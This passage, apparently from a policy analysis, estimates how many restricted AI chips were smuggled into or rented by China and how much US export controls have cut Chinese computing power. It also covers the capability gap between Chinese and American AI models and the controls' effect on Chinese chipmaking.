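Epoch AI also estimated smuggling by counting sellers inside China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts, so sellers advertise them and some talk to reporters. In mid-2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

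The calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year, then adds the chips that go to buyers who arrange their own smuggling. If 75 sellers each sold 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000. If sellers handled 82% of the trade, as Epoch AI assumes in its middle case, the total would be about 183,000.

None of these inputs is well known. Epoch AI allowed for between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It assumed that a typical seller sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the H20 was restricted and the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought in more than $1 billion of chips.

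Epoch AI handled this uncertainty with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total and repeats the process many times. If the ranges are sensible, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For the sellers, the median was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should give the same total. Their medians of 530,000 and 700,000 are close, given the uncertainty. But five of the 12 alleged diversions also appear in the evidence on resale, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro case. The agreement is reassuring, but less so than it would be if two teams had worked from separate evidence.

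### Why the combined figure is higher

Epoch AI combined the two methods by averaging their simulated totals, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median was 660,000, closer to the other method's 700,000 than to the diversion estimate's 530,000, because both sets of totals have a long tail of very high values.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose two methods are each equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1.7 million, so each has a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and the median of their averages is 950,000, which comes from pairing the lowest result with the highest. The extremes also become less likely, because the average is 200,000 or 1.7 million only when both methods give that result.

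Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely independent, and their shared reporting suggests that they are not. The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is therefore probably too high. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but "likely" would be more accurate, because its diversion method alone gives about one chance in 20 that the total is below 180,000.

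### The other estimates

Epoch AI's total is higher than two earlier ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald worked on that estimate. The paper modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

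The newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents for that year. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| H100-equivalents | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
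| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

ChinaTalk's total for both years is more than the sum of the two rows above it because ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as H100s. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, which count for much less.

Most of the disagreement is about which kinds of chips were smuggled. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed. Epoch AI had good reason to do so, since the Financial Times described the B200, a Blackwell chip, as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment alleges that B200s were among the diverted chips. A shift to more powerful chips also explains much of the apparent growth in smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024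 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

The three estimates are not independent, so their similarity does little to confirm them. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers, and some of its ranges, from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller moves, the estimate Epoch AI gets by counting sellers would be wrong in the same direction. A single news story can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips after the Supermicro charges became public.

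One piece of CNAS's evidence, a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, does not depend on its model. The search found 132 listings for restricted chips, and the stock that sellers claimed implied around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. That figure could easily be too high, because sellers may exaggerate and two of them may advertise the same chips. But it also leaves out chips that buyers had already taken away.

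### Malaysia's missing exports

Trade records provide a check that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025, much as Fisman and Wei had compared those of Hong Kong and China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

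China's import figure is more believable than Malaysia's export figure because a Chinese buyer breaks no Chinese law by importing a restricted server, while a trader in Malaysia who declares one as bound for China risks an American investigation. Since 14 July 2025 the trader has also needed a Malaysian permit, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

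The $3.2 billion gap could still have innocent causes, such as disagreement over the origin or destination of servers shipped through Singapore or Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. Fisman and Wei's approach suggests that if smuggling explains the gap, the gap should be much larger for AI servers than for similar goods that nobody needs to hide, and it should have grown when the rules tightened.

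If the whole $3.2 billion gap is smuggled AI servers, the number of chips it represents depends on the servers' price. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000. But smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and if Chinese customs recorded those higher prices, the gap would represent only 90,000 to 120,000 H100-equivalents.

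Adding this figure to the other estimates could count some chips twice, because Epoch AI's list may already include them. But the figure makes the lowest totals harder to believe. If the total were 194,000, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for the two years, Malaysia alone would account for between about half and nearly all of the smuggling, even though the largest alleged case ran through Thailand.

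Malaysian customs has caught some shipments since then. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers seized 72 servers, worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars, that exporters had declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second seizure in October, of servers that exporters had declared as electric components. False declarations like these would produce such a gap, because Malaysia would record components leaving while China recorded servers arriving. Together, the two seizures are worth less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–2025 records.

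## How much more computing power would China have without the chip controls?

Smuggled chips are one of four sources of computing power, or compute, for Chinese companies. They also import foreign chips legally, buy Chinese ones, and rent American chips in other countries. The effect of the export controls on the total is therefore:

effect = counterfactual compute − (legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + remote access)

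Analysts have estimated each item in the brackets. The counterfactual takes more guesswork, and several reasonable guesses give quite different answers.

### What Chinese companies have

The table shows ChinaTalk's estimates of what Chinese companies owned or rented at about the end of 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
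| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Measured this way, about 1.5 million H20s made up nearly half of the legal imports. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. The count uses manufacturers' specifications, which may overstate the performance of the Chinese chips, and it includes chips that have since burned out.

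The range for the total looks too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four lower limits and the four upper limits, and the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling is right, the total is about 3 million.

A Chinese official said in a speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, that the country had 1,590,000 petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). An H100 does about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic. If the official was using that measure, China had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country.

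ChinaTalk also worked backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips and again got 2.8 million, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The second estimate starts with 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock to serve users, raises that to 431,000 to allow for idle time, and adds 128,000 for training new models. It then divides the sum by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips that are working at any moment. But the sum already allows for idle time. Dividing only the chips that are working, about 270,000 on ChinaTalk's figures, gives less than 1.4 million.

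The four categories can also overlap. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips are in South-East Asian data centres serving Chinese customers, they belong under remote access, and adding the two estimates may count them twice. They make up at most 4% of the total, so counting them twice matters much less than the uncertainty about how many chips Chinese companies rent.

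### Where the remote-access figures come from

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk estimated it by adding up plausible sizes for known projects and multiplying the total to allow for unreported deals. The most important known project is a cluster that Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, have in the Malaysian state of Johor.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, found reports of Chinese companies renting about 670,000 H100-equivalents in total, which sets a lower limit. For an upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million that American chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and removing chips that leading American AI developers use left 11 million. Further deductions for smaller buyers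 left about 9 million. Chinese companies can't have rented nearly that many, and King thinks the true number is probably near the lower limit.

King cites ChinaTalk's estimate of one million H100-equivalents as a similar result, but both estimates rely on press reports about the same kinds of deals. The evidence covers about 670,000 of ChinaTalk's million, and the rest is an allowance for what reporters missed.

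The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies get 24% of their computing power by renting chips abroad and 22% from smuggled chips, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. This matches Grunewald's statement that the two make up "almost half" of China's compute. IFP puts remote access at about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which is what ChinaTalk estimated for the end of 2025. Rentals have almost certainly grown since then, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

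Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in South-East Asia to train their latest models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for training large models, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But a training run mainly needs fast connections between its chips, which are all in the same building. The Carnegie Endowment also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. That is about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $18,000 for the servers in the Supermicro case. The rent also covers buildings, electricity and staff, so Tencent didn't necessarily pay a premium for being Chinese.

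The November 2026 rule requires a licence to rent a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, and existing suppliers have until February 2027 to get one or stop. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Tencent paid, that would rent about 390,000 H100-equivalents, though the delayed deals may still go ahead.

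Early November would be a poor baseline for measuring the rule's effect. The US government had been looking into these rentals since August (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). A week before the rule, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity abroad because they expected new limits (The Business Times, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026).

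### China's old share of the market

One way to estimate how much computing power China would have without the controls is to assume that it would have kept its share of sales. China accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls and 13% by mid-2025, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*. The drop in revenue understates the drop in computing power, because much of the money went on H20s, which provide less computing power for the price. China's legal imports were only about 2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that American designers had sold.

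Some of those 20 million were chips that Google and Amazon designed mainly for their own data centres. If these made up a third, other buyers got about 13.3 million, and 22% of that is 2.9 million. Chinese companies would also have bought some domestic chips, and adding half the number of domestic chips they actually bought brings the estimate without the controls to about 3.4 million. A higher estimate of 4.4 million, which is 22% of the full 20 million, assumes that Chinese companies would also have kept pace with Google and Amazon in designing their own chips.

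China might have lost market share even without the chip controls, because American companies increased their spending so quickly. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

### What Chinese companies could afford

A second approach starts with the budgets of Chinese cloud companies. Goldman Sachs forecast that they would raise their capital spending by 65% to about $70 billion in 2025, according to DC Journal's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, which implies about $42 billion in 2024. If they had spent half of each year's money on American AI servers, they would have bought about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. This assumes servers cost $30,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024 and $18,000 in 2025, roughly the manufacturer prices that Epoch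 AI's smuggling cases suggest. The companies already had about 200,000 H100-equivalents from legal purchases before 2024.

Rent is not capital spending, so rented chips are added to the chips that companies would have bought. If Chinese companies had rented half as many chips without the controls as they actually did, the total would again be about 3.4 million. It would be 2.5 million if they had spent a third of the money on AI servers and 4.3 million if they had spent two-thirds.

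The controls affect actual spending. A company that can't buy the chips it wants may build fewer data centres, which would make this estimate too low. But some of the $70 billion went to data centres abroad that may also be counted under remote access, which would make the estimate too high.

### What the factories could make

Without the chip controls, production would still have limited how many chips China could buy. Nvidia's best chips were often in short supply, so selling more of them to China would have left fewer for other buyers, most of them American. Replacing H20s with H100s would have been an exception, because the H20 is a cut-down H100 and takes up roughly as much scarce factory capacity. If Nvidia had sold China 1.5 million H100s instead of 1.5 million H20s, China would have had nearly 1.3 million more H100-equivalents, or about 4.1 million in total, without leaving fewer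 chips for other buyers.

This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. At $30,000 each, 1.5 million H100s would have cost $45 billion, while China paid almost $18 billion for its H20s. The difference would have taken up a large part of the cloud companies' budgets.

Beyond that ceiling, every chip that the controls kept from a Chinese buyer probably went to someone else. If the US government aims to stay ahead, such a chip counts twice, because it lowers China's total and raises the American one. The controls could therefore affect the gap between the countries more than they affect China's computing power.

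### The scenarios side by side

The table compares each counterfactual with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Assumption about a world without controls | Counterfactual | Effect | Share of compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of capital spending goes on American AI servers | 2.5 | −0.3 | none |
| Half of capital spending does | 3.4 | 0.6 | 18% |
| China keeps 22% of chips sold on the open market | 3.4 | 0.6 | 18% |
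| China gets H100s instead of H20s | 4.1 | 1.3 | 32% |
| Two-thirds of capital spending goes on American AI servers | 4.3 | 1.5 | 35% |
| China keeps 22% of all chips | 4.4 | 1.6 | 36% |

A reduction of 0.6 to 1.3 million seems most likely, which is about a fifth to a third of the computing power China would otherwise have had. Uncertainty about the actual total is just as important. The controls reduced Chinese companies' compute in every scenario if the companies had only 1.8 million, but in none if they had 4.8 million.

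Smuggled and rented chips together came to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the US government had stopped both and nothing had replaced them, the controls would have reduced China's computing power by 2.1 to 2.8 million. On these figures, the controls had about 30–45% of their potential effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that in 2027, strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in compute from six times China's total to twelve times. If the American total stayed the same, China would have half as much compute as it would without these measures.

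The effect may have grown during 2026. According to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, IFP estimates that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips this year. That is about 17 million H100-equivalents, even if a B300 is no more powerful than a B200. If a third were again chips that Google and Amazon made for themselves, 22% of the rest would be 2.5 million, which would cost about $45 billion at 2025 prices. Chinese companies could probably have afforded that. IFP expects China's actual total to reach 4.6 million by the end of the year, only 1.8 million above ChinaTalk's figure for 2025.

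More smuggling than IFP assumes could cancel out this difference. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Judging by the power the Supermicro servers would have needed, that could be about 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as IFP's shares imply. The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from their firm's own supply-chain data, which outsiders can't easily check.

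### What the prices suggest

The price premium on smuggled chips provides a partly separate check. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* found that Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025. That summer, servers with eight of these chips cost about 50% more in China than in the United States. The table uses the demand formula from smuggling research to calculate how much such a premium would cut purchases and how much computing power China would have had without it.

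| Price elasticity | Cut in purchases | Counterfactual if China has 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% | 3.4 million |
| −1 | 33% | 4.2 million |
| −2 | 56% | 6.3 million |

The first two rows fit the scenarios well. The third row would give China almost 33% of all the chips that American designers had sold, far above its old market share. So either demand is less elastic than in that row, or the premium did not apply to all of China's computing power.

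The 50% premium didn't apply to all of China's computing power. A company that rented chips in Malaysia may have paid little more than an American customer would. H20 buyers paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, well over twice the price of an H100, though the H20's fast memory made it better value than that price implies. Chips would also have cost more everywhere if Chinese companies had been competing for them freely. The true premium over the price in a world without controls was therefore below 50%, and it reduced purchases by less than a 50% premium would have.

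Other prices vary widely. In one of Epoch AI's cases, chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million, a premium of 106%. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. With an elasticity of −1, these premiums imply cuts of 51% and 22%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, the premium was falling in 2024, partly because smugglers were bringing in more chips and partly because buyers were panicking less. More smuggling means the controls were losing force, but less panic would have lowered prices even if the controls had not weakened.

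Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had jumped to $2.8 million by November 2026. Sellers use "rack" both for a single eight-chip server and for a cabinet that holds several. The price per chip is $350,000 if the rack is one server but $87,500 if it is a cabinet of four, so the premium depends on which kind the buyer gets.

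The direction of prices is easier to interpret than their level. Prices surged while Nvidia was telling its overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese. Companies that can't rent chips abroad may try to buy smuggled ones instead, which would raise the price. Closing one channel would then reduce China's computing power by less than that channel had supplied.

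### The three months without H20s

The US government's restriction on H20 sales to China from April to July 2025 looks like a natural experiment. It suddenly closed a legal source of chips, so a rise in smuggling would show how much of the lost supply buyers could replace.

Nvidia had sold China about 224,000 H100-equivalents of H20 chips, or roughly 45,000 a quarter if sales were spread evenly over about five quarters. Smugglers reportedly brought in $1 billion of chips during the restriction, which Epoch AI estimates was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers therefore seem to have replaced the whole loss.

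That conclusion is probably wrong. Smugglers were already active before April, and many of those chips would have reached China anyway. Buyers may also have stocked up on H20s beforehand. Counting in H100-equivalents also undervalues the H20, and China had been buying about 300,000 H20s a quarter. If an H20 is as good as an H100 for running trained models, the smuggled chips replaced only about 15% of the loss for that purpose.

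The US government lifted the restriction in July, but H20 sales changed little because Beijing then restricted imports itself. Comparing sales before and after July would therefore wrongly suggest that the American restriction had made no difference. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US first lifted the restriction, which suggests that some buyers had turned to smugglers only because they couldn't get H20s. It is unclear whether that demand returned after Beijing restricted imports.

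### The H200s that hardly anyone bought

The H200 licences are an even clearer example. The January 2026 rule capped exports to China at half of sales to American customers, or about 890,000 chips, according to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so using the full cap would have increased the compute inside China by about half. The brief's figure for the increase in China's processing power, over 250%, is higher because it uses a 2026 baseline of only about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which is closer to what China adds in one year than to everything it owns.

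Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered China by November, less than 5% of the cap. Someone who treated the licences as a test of demand might conclude that Chinese companies never wanted many American chips, so the controls had kept out very few.

But Beijing had blocked the chips. In January it told customs agents to stop H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. Beijing also told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, which they could not do under the American licences because those required the chips to stay in China, according to the newsletter AI Central.

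Meanwhile, other Chinese buyers were paying far above the normal price for smuggled Blackwells. That is hard to explain if demand for American chips had disappeared, although some buyers may have wanted Blackwells but not the older H200. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

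The H200 episode is good evidence that if the US government relaxed its controls now, China would get few extra chips through legal channels as long as Beijing kept its own barriers. The episode is poor evidence about the scenarios, which describe a world where the controls had never existed. Beijing wanted more Chinese-made chips before 2022, but the American controls gave it a much stronger reason to turn imports away. If Beijing blocked the H200 partly because of the controls, then they caused some of the 850,000-chip shortfall, even though China refused the chips.

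## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI, or sped up Chinese chipmaking?

The US government restricted chips to keep Chinese AI behind American AI, and chipmaking machines to hold back China's chip industry. If the controls have cut China's computing power by a fifth to a third, the loss should show up in its AI models. The two restrictions can also work against each other, because a ban on Nvidia's chips sends its Chinese customers to Chinese chipmakers.

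### How far behind Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026 the best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models of different generations on one scale. Kimi scored 337, a level that the best proprietary models had reached 93 days earlier with Claude Fable 5.1, from the American developer Anthropic. Anthropic's newest model scored 368.

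The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will until a better downloadable model appears. It also compares open models with proprietary ones rather than China with the United States. A Chinese company may have a better model that nobody can download, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private.

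Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind on hacking tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The choice of test matters a great deal. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

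p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. It should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

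CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding a large gap. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them are not public, so developers could not have trained on those. That makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's, although it covers only one model, from last spring.

Gaps in percentages are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. On a test of difficult science questions, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 got 96% right and DeepSeek V4 got 90%, a gap of only six points, but DeepSeek V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.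 On hard hacking tasks, the scores were 71% and 32%. An average made up mostly of easy tests will show the models as nearly equal, which may be partly why Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as almost completely closed.

The best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind, depending on the task. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could widen again, to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

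### How many months the controls could explain

The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls worked. Even if the gap is only a few months, Chinese models might have been level or ahead without the controls. If it lasts, American companies' bigger budgets could be part of the reason. Epoch AI's averages start in 2023, after the first chip controls, so they include no earlier period for comparison.

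Amazon provides a rough check because it can buy all the chips it can afford. Its Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon may not have been trying to match the frontier, but access to chips isn't enough to keep a developer close to it.

The loss of computing power can be turned into a rough number of months. Let *g* be the number of times that the leading developers' *effective compute* multiplies in a year, where effective compute means computing power multiplied by how efficiently their methods use it. If a rule takes away a share *s* of a country's compute, the delay is the time the leaders need to grow by the same factor:

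delay in months = 12 × log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g)

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, for example, it doubles every 3.6 months, so a country that loses half its compute falls 3.6 months behind where it would have been. The growth rates in the table are illustrative.

| Share of compute lost | Effective compute grows 4× a year | Effective compute grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 1.9 months | 1.2 months |
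| A third | 3.5 months | 2.1 months |
| Two-thirds | 9.5 months | 5.7 months |

The first two rows match the likely effect of the controls on China's total compute, which implies a delay of one to four months. The last row shows roughly what would have happened if the US government had also stopped smuggling and renting. A given chip shortage causes a shorter delay when the field moves faster, so the gap in months can shrink even if the shortage stays the same or grows.

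The calculation assumes that the largest training runs shrank in proportion to total compute, and that Chinese and American developers have equally efficient methods. A Chinese developer that distils an American model can gain ability without doing all the computing that went into it, which would shorten the delay. Talent matters too. China publishes more AI research than any other country, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), and new methods spread quickly once published.

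The controls may even have pushed Chinese developers towards better methods. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted towards techniques that save compute, such as compressing models. They also counted "forks", the copies programmers make of a software project to build on it. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

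This difference-in-differences comparison assumes parallel trends, which is doubtful here. ChatGPT came out within two months of the October 2022 controls and set off a rush in China to build rivals, which would have raised Chinese forks with or without the controls. Jin and colleagues describe the pattern only as an association. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a similarly capable American model on five of seven tests also fits a push towards efficiency, but a company with a small budget would try to save compute anyway.

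### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tencent Cloud executive Wang Qi suggested in 2025 that chip shortages could slow AI adoption in China. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), by the historian Chris Miller, reports both remarks. Feith, who supports the controls, says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called access to chips their main constraint.

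These leaders have reasons to exaggerate the shortage. It is a good excuse for a late or weak product, and complaining about the controls may help persuade Washington to relax them or Beijing to provide subsidies. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, because investors and customers don't like to hear that a company is short of its main input, and Beijing wants companies to show confidence in Chinese chips. Given these mixed motives, their remarks are moderate evidence of a real shortage.

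The companies' actions are stronger evidence. Miller notes that DeepSeek restricted access to its paid service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. Companies rarely turn away paying customers just to appear short of chips. Chinese buyers also paid large premiums for smuggled chips and rented others abroad.

According to media reports, up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, but DeepSeek can still be short of chips while a telecoms company in another province has thousands standing idle. Miller attributes the unused chips to state-owned companies, which bought many of them and ran their data centres badly. He suggests, though he calls the evidence weak, that the controls made this worse by convincing officials that data centres mattered, so that state firms bought chips for political reasons.

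None of this shows how much better Chinese models would be with more chips, since almost any AI developer would like more chips than it has. Liang's remark about money is also not typical, because DeepSeek grew out of a successful hedge fund. By contrast, the analyst Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee that both export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese developers, especially start-ups.

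A chip shortage may also hurt developers after training. A developer needs many chips for a few months to train a model, but it needs chips continuously to serve hundreds of millions of users. Miller concludes that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models by mid-2025, but may have limited how widely companies could offer them. Measuring the gap between the best models would not capture that effect.

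### The machines that SMIC never received

Miller's case that the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking is much stronger. In 2018 the US government began pressing the Netherlands to stop the sale of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. These machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Miller says that without this pressure SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more.

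In the rest of his counterfactual, Beijing would have responded to SMIC's new machines with more public investment. SMIC would have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, behind only TSMC of Taiwan. Western companies, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. Chinese companies would also have had better machines for making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei now buys or smuggles most of its supply from abroad.

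The first step is well supported, because the Dutch government blocked a sale. The later steps are more speculative. Owning EUV machines doesn't guarantee success, since Intel and Samsung have them and still trail TSMC. SMIC would also have had to overtake those two experienced rivals within a few years. Miller's best precedent is the market for simpler chips, where China could buy the necessary machines freely. Chinese companies expanded in that market, and Western ones cut back their investment.

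SMIC's record without the machines supports both sides. It was selling advanced 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, according to a brief on the controls from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). The machine ban therefore didn't stop SMIC from reaching this stage, but a company that could do this with older equipment would probably have gone further with the best. The October 2022 controls came later, so they can't have caused this progress.

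### A bigger share of a smaller market

According to the argument that the controls backfired, Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei spends the revenue on developing better chips. The Chinese government adds subsidies because it no longer trusts foreign suppliers. American companies also lose sales that would have paid for their own research. Nvidia earned $12–15 billion from its H20 chip in China in 2024, according to Brookings.

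Critics often support this argument with the rising share of Chinese chips in the Chinese market. But a supplier's share can rise just because its competitors have left. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. China had reportedly imported about a million cut-down Nvidia chips in 2024. The table starts from these two figures and ignores all other suppliers.

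| | Imports continue | Imports stop | Imports stop and Huawei doubles its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| All chips | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Huawei's share | 17% | 100% | 100% |

Huawei's share jumps from 17% to 100% without it making any more chips, then stays at 100% when its output doubles. In the last column, buyers still get only a third as many chips as before. Much of the rise in the Chinese share during 2026 likewise came from a drop in imports, since Beijing itself turned most Nvidia chips away.

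Total output is therefore a better measure. US licences would allow about a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). That puts expected Chinese output below 500,000 chips. If each is as powerful as an H200, they amount to less than 3% of the roughly 17 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress expects American companies to produce this year.

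The Council on Foreign Relations goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to believe, because if Huawei starts from 200,000 H100-equivalents, a hundredfold increase would bring it to 20 million. Nvidia alone would then have to make more than 40 million in 2027, over twice what all American companies are expected to produce in 2026. Still, nobody expects Huawei to grow that much, and the gap is enormous even without the exaggeration.

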